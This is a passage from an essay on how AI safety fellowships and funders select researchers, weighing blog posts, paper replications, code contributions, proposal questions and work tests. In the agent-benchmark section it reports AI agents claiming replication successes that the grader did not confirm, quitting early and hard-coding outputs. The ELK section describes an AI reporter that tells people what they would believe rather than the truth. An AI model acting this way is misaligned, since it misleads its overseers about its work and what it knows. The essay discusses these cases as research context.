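One small example comes from *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, where the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and small projects, answered questions after their August 2019 funding round. A commenter observed that most of the fund's recent grants for independent AI safety research had gone to people with little or no online presence. They would have been more excited to fund people who wrote interesting posts and comments on LessWrong, and named five: John Wentworth, Steve Byrnes, Ofer G., Morgan Sinclaire and Evan Hubinger.

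The list looks good as a forecast, since Wentworth later became a MATS mentor and Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic. But a list of five has no comparison group, and the commenter picked the most impressive writers on the site, who are not typical of beginners with a blog. Hubinger also had other evidence in his favour, since another participant believed he was already working at OpenAI with Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher.

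A fund manager agreed with the commenter about active online contributors, and explained that few of them had applied. Another participant was less impressed by forum writing, saying that most alignment researchers posted little or nothing, and that the people one met at private research retreats or when visiting research institutes were better on average than those who posted. This may well have been true, but somebody had chosen whom to invite to the retreats, while anyone could post, so the comparison doesn't show that an invitation is a better signal than an excellent post. The same participant also expected at least one of the fund's managers to be biased towards people who used LessWrong.

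One of the five replied too. The fund had rejected their earlier application, a low-effort one with no public posts or references. They guessed that people who write online are slightly more isolated than other researchers, because those with knowledgeable colleagues can get feedback in conversation. The original commenter also found it hard to join private discussions, because of missing invitations, travel costs and eligibility rules. For people in this position, a post may be the only evidence of research ability that a stranger can check, which is probably the best reason for selectors to read it.

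If many good researchers don't post, though, selectors shouldn't mark applicants down for not having posted. Suppose one applicant in ten is strong, and that 30% of strong applicants have written a good post, compared with 10% of the rest. A good post then raises the chance that an applicant is strong from 10% to 25%, while the lack of a good post lowers it only to 8%.

### Whether posts predict later research

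The MATS selection analysis, *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, has the most relevant data, but it doesn't directly test blog posts as a predictor. Its regressions included a score for publication record but no separate measure of informal writing.

Another of its studies, *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, offers indirect evidence. Among about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, the amount and duration of their involvement in AI safety barely predicted whether any stream would rank them, with AUCs near 0.5. A score for each applicant's theory of change, meaning their account of how their work would reduce the risks from AI, predicted ranking somewhat better, with an AUC of 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.69). Part of that predictive power reflects earlier screening, since low scorers were less likely to reach the streams. Among applicants on the Empirical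 track who did reach them, the AUC was 0.61.

The result suggests that selectors learn more from how applicants explain their thinking than from how long they have been involved, which is a reason to read posts instead of counting them. This evidence is indirect, since it concerns theories of change and a stream's ranking rather than blog posts and later research. Reading the posts wouldn't take long. About 600 applicants reached the final stage that summer. If a third of them had linked to a post, and a reader had spent ten minutes on each, reading them all would have taken about 33 hours.

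A test of whether posts predict research ability would need a measure of success that doesn't depend on posting. In MATS's alumni survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme, and the most common type of publication was a LessWrong post. A study that counted these posts as publications would probably find that people who post before a fellowship also post after it, which could reflect habit as much as ability.

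A programme could ask two researchers to grade each applicant's best post without seeing the author's name or the post's karma, and hide the grades from mentors until the fellowship ends. It could then compare both the grades and the karma with an independent assessment of each fellow's later work. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 would take about 200 fellows who had written a post before applying, so even MATS would need at least two cohorts.

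## Paper replications and open-source contributions

Replicating a paper means repeating its experiment to see whether it gives the published result. A replication is easier to judge than most blog posts because the selector already knows roughly what the result should be. Replication also suits beginners, who can repeat many interpretability experiments on small models within a few days. But AI agents can now do some of this work, and sometimes all of it when the paper's code is public.

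### The steps of a replication

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, is a typical paper for a beginner to replicate. The authors gave language models simple true and false statements, for instance about which country a city is in, and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. They then looked for a probe, a simple rule that can tell from the activations whether a statement is true. One of their probes uses only the difference between two averages:

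*d* = mean activation on true statements − mean activation on false statements

The probe classifies a new statement with activation *x* as true if *d* · *x* is above a threshold.

The replicator first chooses a claim to test. A sensible choice here would be the claim that a probe trained on statements about cities also works on other subjects, since the paper's conclusion would be much weaker without it. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents reproduce papers, uses the cheapest experiment that still establishes a paper's central claim, a rule that would also work for people. The applicant's choice shows whether they have understood the argument and can plan within a budget.

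Rebuilding the code and data shows engineering skill and how closely the applicant reads, because papers leave out details. The applicant has to work out which of the model's layers to record, and whether to record at the last word or the full stop. Someone who runs the released code skips nearly all of this work, so a write-up should state which parts are the applicant's own.

A match with the paper's main figure suggests that an applicant's code works, but the applicant knew the target in advance and could have adjusted the settings until the results matched. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) remove the figure from the paper before an agent starts work. Visual similarity to the figure makes up only a fifth of the agent's grade. The rest depends on whether the replication supports the scientific claim, whether the experiment tests what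 the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it acted honestly. A selector could grade applicants on much the same criteria.

Some of the replicator's results usually differ from the paper's. Suppose the replicator's probe scores 95% on statements about cities but only 20% on the same statements with "not" added, far below the published figure. A bug that scrambled the activations would give about 50%, so the 20% needs another explanation. The probe may be detecting whether the city is in the country, regardless of what the sentence asserts, in which case it would classify "Paris is not in France" as true. The replicator can test this by training a new probe on both kinds of statement and trying it on fresh ones. This is very close to original research, because several explanations fit the result and the replicator has to design an experiment to distinguish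 them.

The last step is to add one extension, which can vary a lot in difficulty. One MATS mentor gives the example of a method for finding where a model represents refusal. Applying it to another model is easy because the replicator can reuse the data, while applying it to another concept is harder. With truth probes, the easy extension is to try a newer model. Testing whether the probe can detect a model lying in conversation is harder, because it requires new data and a decision about what counts as a lie.

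A selector can learn more from an applicant's account of what went wrong in a replication, and from their extension of it, than from a matched figure, because the applicant couldn't look up the answers to those parts. The organisers of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge have come to a similar view. When the challenge began in 2018, participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported what happened. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the most insightful entries were always those that tested a paper's claims in new settings and found their limits. The organisers now value a well-documented failure as much as a confirmation.

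The challenge is now an official track at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Entrants must first have their paper accepted by the journal TMLR, so a selector who sees one of these papers can trust that expert reviewers have read it. But few beginners can wait for a journal's decision before they apply.

### A replication that others built on

In late 2022, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, proposed using a sparse autoencoder to break a model's activations into simpler parts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They hoped each direction would stand for one concept, which single neurons often don't. The method worked on simulated data but didn't work well on real language models, and Conjecture kept the code private.

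In June 2023, Hoagy Cunningham, who was about to start at MATS, and Logan Riggs, an independent researcher, replicated the part that used simulated data and released their own code. The true features of simulated data are known, so the result is simple to check. The replicator measures the cosine similarity between each true feature and the most similar learned direction, then averages across features to get a score, where 1 means perfect recovery.

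With three co-authors, including Sharkey, they extended the method to real language models by training sparse autoencoders on small open models. They then had one language model describe each direction the autoencoders found and another predict from the description when that direction would be active. The predictions were better for these directions than for single neurons or for directions found with older statistical methods. The group also reported that this advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared in the last.

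Sparse autoencoders became one of the most widely used tools in interpretability. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents using a public dictionary of 131,072 sparse autoencoder features.

Most replications lead to nothing like this. But the June 2023 post offered a selector good evidence besides the matching figures. The replicators had rebuilt private code and made it public, and they listed the experiments on real models and the test of interpretability as their next steps.

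### What mentors advise

Older advice to newcomers in interpretability was to engage deeply with one exciting paper and try to replicate most of it. By September 2025, one MATS mentor was instead recommending at most a month on the basics, followed by two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, such as replicating a paper's key result and then extending it. The mentor advised beginners to then take on longer projects in sprints of one or two weeks, abandon most of them, and write up the ones that go well.

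The mentor considers good public research an applicant's best credential because people hiring need evidence that is hard to fake. The mentor also wants beginners to use language models heavily for coding, but to rewrite the key experiments by hand before publishing if a model wrote most of the code.

Mentors have also changed their minds about what is worth extending. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes his team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now prefers work that it can test on practical tasks with current models. A note added to the September guide in December 2025 points readers to this approach. An applicant who replicates a method for steering a model's behaviour would therefore probably do better to compare it with changing the prompt than to map the model's internals in more detail. Replicating an older paper is still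 good practice, but extending a line of work that the field has abandoned may suggest that the applicant hasn't kept up.

### How well AI agents replicate papers

In 2025, OpenAI's PaperBench used detailed rubrics to grade AI agents' attempts to replicate 20 machine learning papers without the authors' code. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers, machine learning PhDs scored 41% in 48 hours, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1.

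Agents have since become very good at rerunning code that already works. Salunkhe and colleagues report that CORE-Bench, which tests this, is now effectively saturated. Their own test covers 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, they chose in advance one number for the agent to reproduce, and a separate language model traced each reported result back to the run that produced it.

| What the papers' authors released | Best agent's success rate | Chance of at least one success in ten papers |
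|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% (14 of 34) | over 99% |
| Code and data | 27% (9 of 33) | 96% |
| Data only | 15% (5 of 33) | 81% |

The last column assumes that someone runs the agent on ten randomly chosen papers of that kind. A run cost about $12 on average, so ten would cost about $120. An applicant could then publish the best replication and never mention the failures. A selector therefore learns very little from one matched figure, even when the paper has no released code.

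These success rates probably understate what applicants can now achieve, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money. An applicant can also step in when the agent gets stuck. For comparison, one sustained human effort, with different papers and conditions, reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code.

The agents' mistakes suggest what to look for in a person's write-up. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed runs used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so most of the agents gave up or reported success early. The grader confirmed 10 of the 43 reproductions that one model, MiniMax-M2.7, reported as successful. When successful agents had to rebuild a method, they compared the rebuilt part with a figure in the paper before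 running the full experiment. An applicant who reports such intermediate checks has probably done more than accept an agent's answer.

In another study, *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, an agent matched all 158 targets in 12 runs over four papers. However, the agent's workflow turned the papers' claims into targets, and repeated runs divided the same paper into different targets. Hitting such targets is easier than reproducing a number that someone else has set.

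Falck and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to direct the frontier model GPT-5.5 as its programmer. Faraday scored higher than both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 60% of tasks from a field outside its training. The researchers attribute this to better scientific habits, such as implementing the mechanism behind a claim instead of hard-coding the output, and scaling an experiment down without changing what it tests. The score calls for some caution because it came from the kind of AI judge that Faraday had trained against, though human experts agreed with the judge on examples where it preferred Faraday. If the result holds, agents can learn some of the habits that now distinguish a thoughtful replication.

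Interpretability agents still have trouble interpreting their results. Tan and colleagues asked agents to find the dictionary feature that best represents a concept, such as text in Portuguese. The best agent scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for features chosen by experts. Agents almost matched the experts at finding features that respond only to the right texts, with a top score of 92.9 against 98.9. They did much worse at finding features that, when amplified, change what the model writes, with a top score of 31.5 against 57.8. The agents also often misread their own measurements. This task differs from replication but resembles a good extension, and for now a person who interprets results carefully can still add a lot.

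### Checking a replication

Agent-assisted replications can be valuable. In a 19-day challenge that Hugging Face helped to organise in summer 2026, 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from ICML, another leading conference. The instructions in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* are addressed to the agent and cover every step from identifying the claims to writing the conclusion. Abid's summary, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that participants fully reproduced 266 papers and found real errors, some of which the authors have confirmed and begun to correct. But separate attempts at the same paper conflicted in 242 cases, and reviewers later disproved some of the claimed errors.

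The number of replications on a CV means little. A commenter who reconstructed the challenge's leaderboard under a post by the runner-up, ProCreations, counted 363 replication reports from the top entrant, about 19 a day. Some of the reports had little to do with the paper they covered. In one, titled *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, the entrant checked whether a model solved more of ten problems when given several attempts, and called this a faithful proxy for the paper's claims. Another report with the same title gives the same justification for a different paper. However, the entrant expected only the small credit available for toy-scale tests.

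An applicant could attempt ten papers and show only the best replication. To guard against this, a selector can ask for a list of every paper the applicant attempted, or choose the paper. The selector can also pick one number from the write-up and ask for the script and log that produced it. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* required entrants for its two special awards, one of which was for replications with a human in the loop, to publish a record of what their agents did. A selector can use such a record to see whether the agent or the person noticed that a result looked wrong.

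Automated checking could help programmes with hundreds of replications to read. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that examines the code and data behind interpretability research as well as the write-up. The agent agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. A programme could use something similar to find suspicious results, then spend ten minutes asking the applicant about them. Asking the applicant to predict what would happen if one part of the experiment changed would be better than asking for a summary, which anyone can rehearse.

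### Merged code

Some applicants have contributed to software that other researchers use. TransformerLens is a library for reading and altering a language model's activations. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a framework for running evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Outsiders can propose changes to both by submitting a set of edits, called a pull request. Automated tests check the edits, and the maintainers comment on them and merge them if satisfied.

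A contributor who adds a new model to TransformerLens must convert the model's parameters into the library's format, then show that the converted model gives the same outputs as the original on the same text. A small mistake in how the model tracks word positions could leave its writing fluent but make every later experiment slightly wrong, and finding such a mistake takes engineering skill. Adding a published benchmark to Inspect amounts to a replication, because the contributor must rebuild the prompts and scoring and check that known models get roughly their published scores.

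The discussion around a pull request shows how the contributor communicates, including whether they described the problem clearly and what they did when a maintainer disagreed. It also gives some evidence of reliability. Someone who returned after two rounds of criticism, and a month later fixed a bug that their change had caused, will probably finish other work too. Several contributions over half a year are better evidence of reliability than one large one.

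A merged contribution is better evidence than an applicant's own unreviewed repository, because maintainers will have to look after the code and so have a reason to be careful about what they approve. But they also merge spelling corrections, so the selector has to check how hard the change was. The number of lines is a poor guide, because reformatting can touch thousands of them while a fix for a subtle numerical error may need two. The original bug report, other people's failed attempts to fix it, and the reviewers' objections are more useful. The selector can also check whether the task was labelled as suitable for newcomers, since projects often label easy tasks this way, and should make sure that nobody has since reversed the change.

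A name in a project's Git history is weak evidence of authorship, because Git, the system that records changes to code, accepts whatever name and email address a contributor types in. A pull request comes from a logged-in account, and the applicant can prove that the account is theirs by adding a link or a short code to its profile. The selector should also look for co-authors, and can ask a maintainer how much help the applicant needed. An AI agent may still have written the code and even the replies to reviewers, so a short conversation about why the applicant rejected an alternative design is a better check than the code alone.

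Bug reports are a smaller contribution, and AI agents are becoming good at finding the same problems. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected problems that people had reported when trying to reproduce 1,149 recent machine learning papers. According to oracore.dev, the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, found at least one problem related to a human report for about 90% of the papers. This is fairly easy to achieve, because an agent that lists enough possible problems will usually include one that people reported. Still, a report that a script crashes is now weak evidence of skill, and a report that traces a wrong result to its cause and includes a tested fix is much stronger evidence.

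### Execution without a choice of problem

Someone else has already chosen the problem in a replication, and usually in a pull request that fixes a known bug, so an applicant could do both well without knowing what is worth studying. Extending a replication is only slightly better evidence of this knowledge, because the original paper suggests most of the obvious extensions.

A programme looking for someone to carry out a well-defined project should take a good replication seriously. Fellows often get their projects from a mentor, and Anthropic tells applicants that it cares about the ability to execute. A mentor who recommends short replications also reports that weak engineering is one of the most common reasons the mentor's team turns down otherwise promising researchers.

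However, the work of execution is changing. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their researchers increasingly leave running experiments to agents and decide for themselves which results to trust. A junior researcher on such a team needs to notice when an agent has measured the wrong thing. A candidate's account of what went wrong in a replication shows this ability better than the working code does.

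How well replications and open-source contributions predict later research is unknown. The MATS selection analysis has no separate score for replications or merged code. A programme could grade a replication's matched figure, account of failures and extension separately, then check which grades agree with mentors' later ratings.

Small funders should ask for more than a replication before they pay for independent work, because the applicant may have no mentor to suggest the next problem. For these funders, a modest extension that the applicant chose and can defend is better evidence than a perfect replication of a difficult paper.

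## Application questions that ask for research ideas or critiques

Replications and merged code are good evidence that an applicant can carry out a project, but weak evidence that they can choose one. Programmes can test the ability to choose more directly by asking applicants to propose research or criticise someone else's. MATS was already relying on questions like these in 2022, when it asked each mentor to write questions that would be enough to identify people they would be happy to supervise. In 2023, according to *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort*, it judged applications mainly on applicants' answers and research experience.

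### What MATS mentors have asked

One successful applicant from 2022 published the application questions and their answers as *My SERI MATS Application*. A mentor, Alex Gray, had asked applicants to pick a risk that future language models might pose and explain how to demonstrate it in a model available at the time, such as GPT-2. Applicants then had to design a measure of progress on the risk, say how they would spend $10,000 on useful data, and suggest a technique that would improve the measure. These later questions are hard to answer if the chosen risk is too vague to test.

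Recent questions seem more open. An applicant to the autumn 2026 round answered 14 questions for nine streams and reports that the most common kind asked for a research direction that interested them. In 2024, some mentors asked for follow-up research to a published paper. Follow-up questions are easier for a beginner because the paper supplies the background, and the answers are easier to compare if everyone starts from the same paper.

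Other mentors ask applicants to critique existing work. MATS's *Deceptive Alignment* gives the application questions for Evan Hubinger's stream, probably for the winter of 2023–24, when *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* listed him as a mentor. The questions are about *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper he co-wrote on the danger that training could produce a model with goals its developers didn't intend. Applicants had to summarise the paper's most important arguments without using any of its special terms, which is a good test because it is hard to pass by only repeating those terms. They then answered one of three essay prompts, including one that asked which argument in the paper was most likely to be wrong.

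*Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises* reproduces the much harder questions that Vivek Hebbar and Nate Soares set for their 2022 stream. In one, applicants take a published proposal for aligning AI, choose a specific task such as protecting a diamond from robbers, and describe the training process concretely. They then pick two or three arguments from a well-known list of reasons to expect disaster and decide whether each is valid, what exactly would go wrong, and what loopholes it has. Finally, they change the proposal to get around one of the arguments and say whether the change works. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, offered prizes of around $5,000 for excellent answers, because good answers would be valuable as research.

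None of these questions asks outright what evidence would change the applicant's mind, but another of Hebbar's comes close. Applicants design a scheme that would make an AI fill the universe with diamond, given unlimited computing power, then suppose the scheme has failed and explain how. In a 2026 essay for OpenAI's stream, the applicant to nine streams described, unprompted, how various intermediate results would affect their thinking. Mentors could ask for this directly, because someone who can name the result that would make them drop a project has probably thought about what the experiment measures.

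How much a mentor learns from an applicant's proposal depends on who chooses the project. For summer 2026, the mentors of a MATS stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assigned the project direction themselves, so a strong proposal would have shown them a skill that the fellow would barely use. The mentor of a stream on AI control, which studies how to use models safely even if they can't be trusted, suggested several projects but let fellows pitch their own, so a proposal was closer to a sample of the work.

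### Grading a proposal

A single grade doesn't show why a proposal is good or bad. Someone who knows the literature can write a sensible but obvious proposal, while a newcomer can have an original idea that would take 40 people a year to carry out. Graders should therefore score originality, feasibility and knowledge of the field separately. Scoring every proposal on one criterion before starting the next helps keep a good impression on one from affecting the other scores.

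Feasibility is the easiest to check, often with simple arithmetic. The 2022 applicant answered Gray's question about the $10,000 by proposing to pay people $15 an hour to write down nearly every way of rephrasing a sentence, and estimated that this would cover a few thousand sentences. The money buys about 670 hours, or 13 minutes per sentence for 3,000 sentences. That is too little time to list every paraphrase unless the sentence is very short. However, the applicant had seen that the method was slow, and suggested having a language model propose paraphrases for people to accept or reject. Graders should give some credit to applicants who notice weaknesses in their own plans.

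A grader can judge an applicant's knowledge of the field by finding the closest earlier work and checking whether the applicant mentions it and explains how their idea differs. Applicants from outside the field will sometimes reinvent a published idea. They should get a low mark for knowledge, but independently having the same good idea as an expert is evidence of ability. A short conversation should help establish whether they had the idea independently.

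Originality is harder to judge. The 2026 applicant regretted writing one essay about a technique that many people were discussing at the time, and advises others not to propose a follow-up already suggested in the paper. Graders can check for both problems by counting how many other applicants had the same idea and reading the paper's discussion of future work. But an idea can be rare because it is bad, so graders should give credit for originality only if the applicant gives a reason to expect useful results.

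Programmes should be especially careful if they use language models to grade answers. Research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that model-written reviews of papers overemphasise technical validity and underemphasise novelty, compared with experts' reviews.

### What two applicants thought had counted

Applicants disagree about how much the written answers matter. One applicant to the 2024 round concluded that they mattered less than expected. This applicant wrote answers for 13 mentors, only three of whom offered an interview, but was interviewed by 12 mentors in total. Five mentors accepted the applicant, including one whose questions the applicant hadn't had time to answer. The most common interview topic was research ideas for a question the mentor planned to study, and mentors often asked follow-up questions to make the ideas more concrete.

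Brainstorming of this kind tests much the same skill as a written proposal, but it also lets the mentor raise an objection and see how the applicant responds. However, it favours people who think quickly aloud, which research seldom requires.

The autumn 2026 applicant, by contrast, came to think their essay was the main reason OpenAI's stream had interviewed them, after the interviewer brought it up. They had no machine learning experience on their CV, and the other eight streams they applied to rejected them. OpenAI's stream gave them a place after the interview.

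The two accounts are compatible. The 2024 applicant had worked on a benchmark for removing dangerous knowledge from models, and on tests of AI agents at METR, an AI evaluation organisation. Mentors could already see relevant research on the CV, so an essay could add less. The 2026 applicant's CV gave mentors much less evidence of AI research, though it included three papers in mathematics and automated planning, one with a well-known co-author. Neither case shows how much an essay can help someone who has published nothing.

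The 2024 applicant was also mostly describing the last stage of selection. Interview invitations sometimes included figures, such as nine candidates interviewed out of 200 for one place. Brainstorming might well decide between those nine, but the mentor had already eliminated the other 191 by some other method.

According to two self-reports, at least one mentor in 2024 accepted someone who hadn't answered the written questions, and at least one interviewer in 2026 knew an applicant's essay well enough to discuss it. Two reports can't show how often either happens. Both applicants were also successful, neither saw the mentors' notes, and MATS changed its process between the two rounds. The eight rejections are hard to interpret too. All nine streams could see the same CV, so the essays may have made the difference, but the streams were also looking for different people.

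MATS could better assess how useful its application essays are by having someone grade a sample without seeing the CVs. It could then check how well those grades predict interviews, offers and, for the people admitted, mentors' later ratings.

### The Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in effect set an application question open to anyone. The problem, called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is how to make an AI report what it knows. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief steals the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone. ARC wanted a way to train a *reporter*, a system that uses the AI's knowledge to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

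People can label only the training examples they understand. On those examples, an honest reporter gives the same answers as a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Training might produce either one, and the human simulator would be wrong about the theft.

Entrants proposed training methods, and ARC looked for counterexamples, meaning cases in which a method would still produce a human simulator. A commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals* who had sent ARC two rough ideas reports that ARC thought its existing counterexamples covered them. Entrants could test an idea against the known counterexamples before submitting it, which is a good feature of the contest.

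The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About one proposal in six won a full prize, worth $7,800 on average.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) ELK contest picked out at least one person who became a prominent researcher. In the first round, ARC evaluated proposals from 25 people and gave eight of them a total of $70,000 (*ELK First Round Contest Winners*). The largest award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks, who later co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth* and appears on MATS's list of mentors for winter 2026. ARC would also have given $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky if he hadn't been on its board. That is mildly reassuring about the judging, though ARC already knew him.

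Testing whether the contest was good at finding researchers would require comparing the winners' later work with that of the other entrants. That comparison would be imperfect, because the prize money and attention may have helped the winners' careers. The contest seems to have done less to solve ELK itself. About a year later, a LessWrong curator knew of no entry that anyone had considered both new and extremely promising. This is only weak evidence against the contest as a way to find people, since a beginner can reason well about a problem without solving it.

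An open contest also makes it hard to tell who deserves credit for an idea. In a comment on the *ELK First Round Contest Winners* announcement, one prizewinner estimated that they would have been half as likely to have their idea without reading a comment by Scott Viteri. They suggested that ARC give Viteri 25% of the prize, based on the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which the people could arrive. Viteri adds nothing if he arrives first and raises the idea's relative chance from 0.5 to 1 if he arrives second, for an average contribution of 0.25. Viteri later won $10,000 for a proposal of his own.

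Fellowship applicants don't normally see each other's answers, so their essays should be better evidence of individual originality, at least if they wrote them without help from other people or AI.

### Whether highly rated ideas lead to good research

Contests and application forms both reward ideas that nobody has tried yet. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested what happens when someone tries them. It used ideas from an earlier study, in which human experts and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed projects that a researcher could complete within three months. Expert reviewers had already scored the ideas.

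The researchers randomly assigned 43 people with research experience one idea each to carry out. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and the AI had written 24. The participants spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas had come from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
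|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the humans' on every measure before they were carried out and lower on every measure afterwards. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more, but the final difference between the two groups could be due to chance when each project is treated as one data point.

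Reviewers of the untested ideas often assumed that the method would work and rarely looked closely at the experimental design. For example, one AI-written idea included a study with native speakers of several languages, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The person who ran the project replaced the native speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained that this made the results hard to trust. Participants replaced human evaluations that the AI had proposed in six projects, though excluding those projects didn't change the study's conclusions. A mentor reading proposals could easily make the same mistake by crediting an applicant for an impressive experiment that they couldn't afford to run.

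For selection, it matters more whether ideas that scored well in advance also turned out well. Si and colleagues report that scores before and after the ideas were carried out were weakly correlated in most cases, and moderately negatively correlated for excitement about the AI's ideas. But the samples are tiny. With 19 human ideas, an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation of 0.45.

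The study may also make application essays look less useful than they are. Si and colleagues gave each idea to a participant who was not allowed to substantially change the method, but selectors want to know what the applicant will do, often on a different project. Someone who writes a careful plan may also run careful experiments and abandon bad ideas early, which the study couldn't measure. It covered only new ways of prompting language models, so the results might differ for other kinds of research.

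At MATS, reviewers grade the research plan that each fellow writes and then carries out. These grades correlate weakly with mentors' ratings, with a pooled correlation of about 0.13 across 256 fellows (95% interval roughly 0 to 0.25). *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that the correlation fell with each cohort, but a drop this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time.

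Range restriction probably lowers the pooled correlation, and mentors help shape the plans, which could hide differences between fellows. Still, fellows write the plans after weeks of work on the topic, so it would be surprising if a 300-word application answer predicted their ratings much better.

### Proposals compared with critiques

Critique questions avoid some of these problems. Every applicant reads the same text, and the grader can decide in advance what a good answer contains, without guessing how an experiment would turn out. Applicants also need to know less about recent work in the field.

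One of the 2022 questions, from the mentor Leo Gao, concerned a failed approach to ELK. Suppose researchers deliberately train some human simulators, and then penalise any new reporter that resembles them. They could measure the resemblance by comparing answers on new examples, or by comparing weights, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. Gao asked applicants to explain why this doesn't work. A key for the question might look like this:

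| What the grader looks for | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains that the penalty is meant to make training favour the honest reporter | 1 |
| Describes a reporter that answers differently from the known simulators but still reports only what some person would believe | 3 |
| Explains that networks with very different weights can give the same answers | 2 |
| Notices that the penalty can also hit the honest reporter, which agrees with the simulators whenever people aren't fooled | 2 |
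| States what would have to be true for the penalty to work | 2 |
| Makes an objection that is false or irrelevant | −1 each |

The successful applicant's published answer would get about 3 out of 10. The applicant suggests that a new reporter could differ from the known simulators and still be a simulator, but gives no concrete example, so the answer earns two of the three points for that argument. It earns two more because the applicant explains that a network can end up with any of a huge number of weight combinations. It loses one because the applicant objects that nobody can efficiently check whether two networks compute the same function. Penalizing similarity requires only a rough measure of it, which a sample of examples could provide.

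The applicant wrote the answers quickly, and Gao may have been looking for something else. But if a mentor would want to work with someone whose answer scores 3, the key is too harsh. Two graders could separately score a dozen old answers with the key, then rewrite any line they often disagree on.

The deduction in the last row is there because critique questions can reward fault-finding. An applicant who lists ten objections will probably include the right one. Another solution is to give applicants an argument in numbered steps, plant errors in some of them, and calculate

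score = share of flawed steps flagged − share of sound steps flagged

If two of eight steps are flawed, someone who flags all eight scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as someone who flags none. Someone who finds both flaws but also flags one sound step scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

A very good applicant may find a flaw that the grading key omits, so graders should be free to give the points for any serious objection that holds up. For mathematical questions, the mentor should decide beforehand whether a clumsy but correct proof gets full marks. After applications closed for one theoretical MATS stream, a reader thought they could put together tedious proofs for two of its questions without gaining any general insight, and asked what the questions were meant to test. Mentors also need new questions each round, since applicants can publish the old ones with their answers.

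The main weakness of a critique is that it doesn't show whether the applicant can come up with anything better, since some people can find problems with every proposal but never make one of their own. Hebbar's exercise addresses this by having applicants repair the proposal and then look for problems with the repair. A programme with room for only one question could use a shorter version that gives every applicant the same flawed proposal and asks for its most serious flaw, a change that would fix it, and a result that would show the change hadn't worked. Graders could check the flaw against a key and mark the change for originality and feasibility.

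## Work tests and paid trial projects

A good critique shows that an applicant can reason about research, and a replication shows that they can carry out an experiment. A work test can show both by having the applicant do a small piece of research. In 1968 Wernimont and Campbell argued that employers relied too much on tests as signs of a person's dispositions, when past performance was the best predictor of future performance. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) reports that they recommended looking through an applicant's experience for examples of what the job requires and using a work sample if there were none. Applicants who have never published have few such examples, so the work test has to provide one.

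### Neel Nanda's application task

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, sets an unusually demanding work test for applicants to his MATS stream. In a comment quoted in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, he says that he relies heavily on this test to choose whom to admit and does not interview applicants.

For the round that opened in August 2025, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, trying to make progress on an interpretability problem of their choice. They sent him a write-up and an executive summary, for which he allowed up to two more hours. Applicants could study for as long as they liked before starting the timed work. Nanda gave them a long list of suggested problems and examples of successful write-ups. He accepted existing work but held it to a higher standard, and he encouraged applicants to use language models, which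 MATS's general process mostly forbids.

In *August 2025 review*, the applicant lmmontoya-ai (2025) describes spending about 18 hours on the task in one week. Nanda's guide had led them to models trained to play Taboo, a game in which players hint at a secret word without saying it. They tried to separate a model's knowledge of the word from whatever stops the model from saying it.

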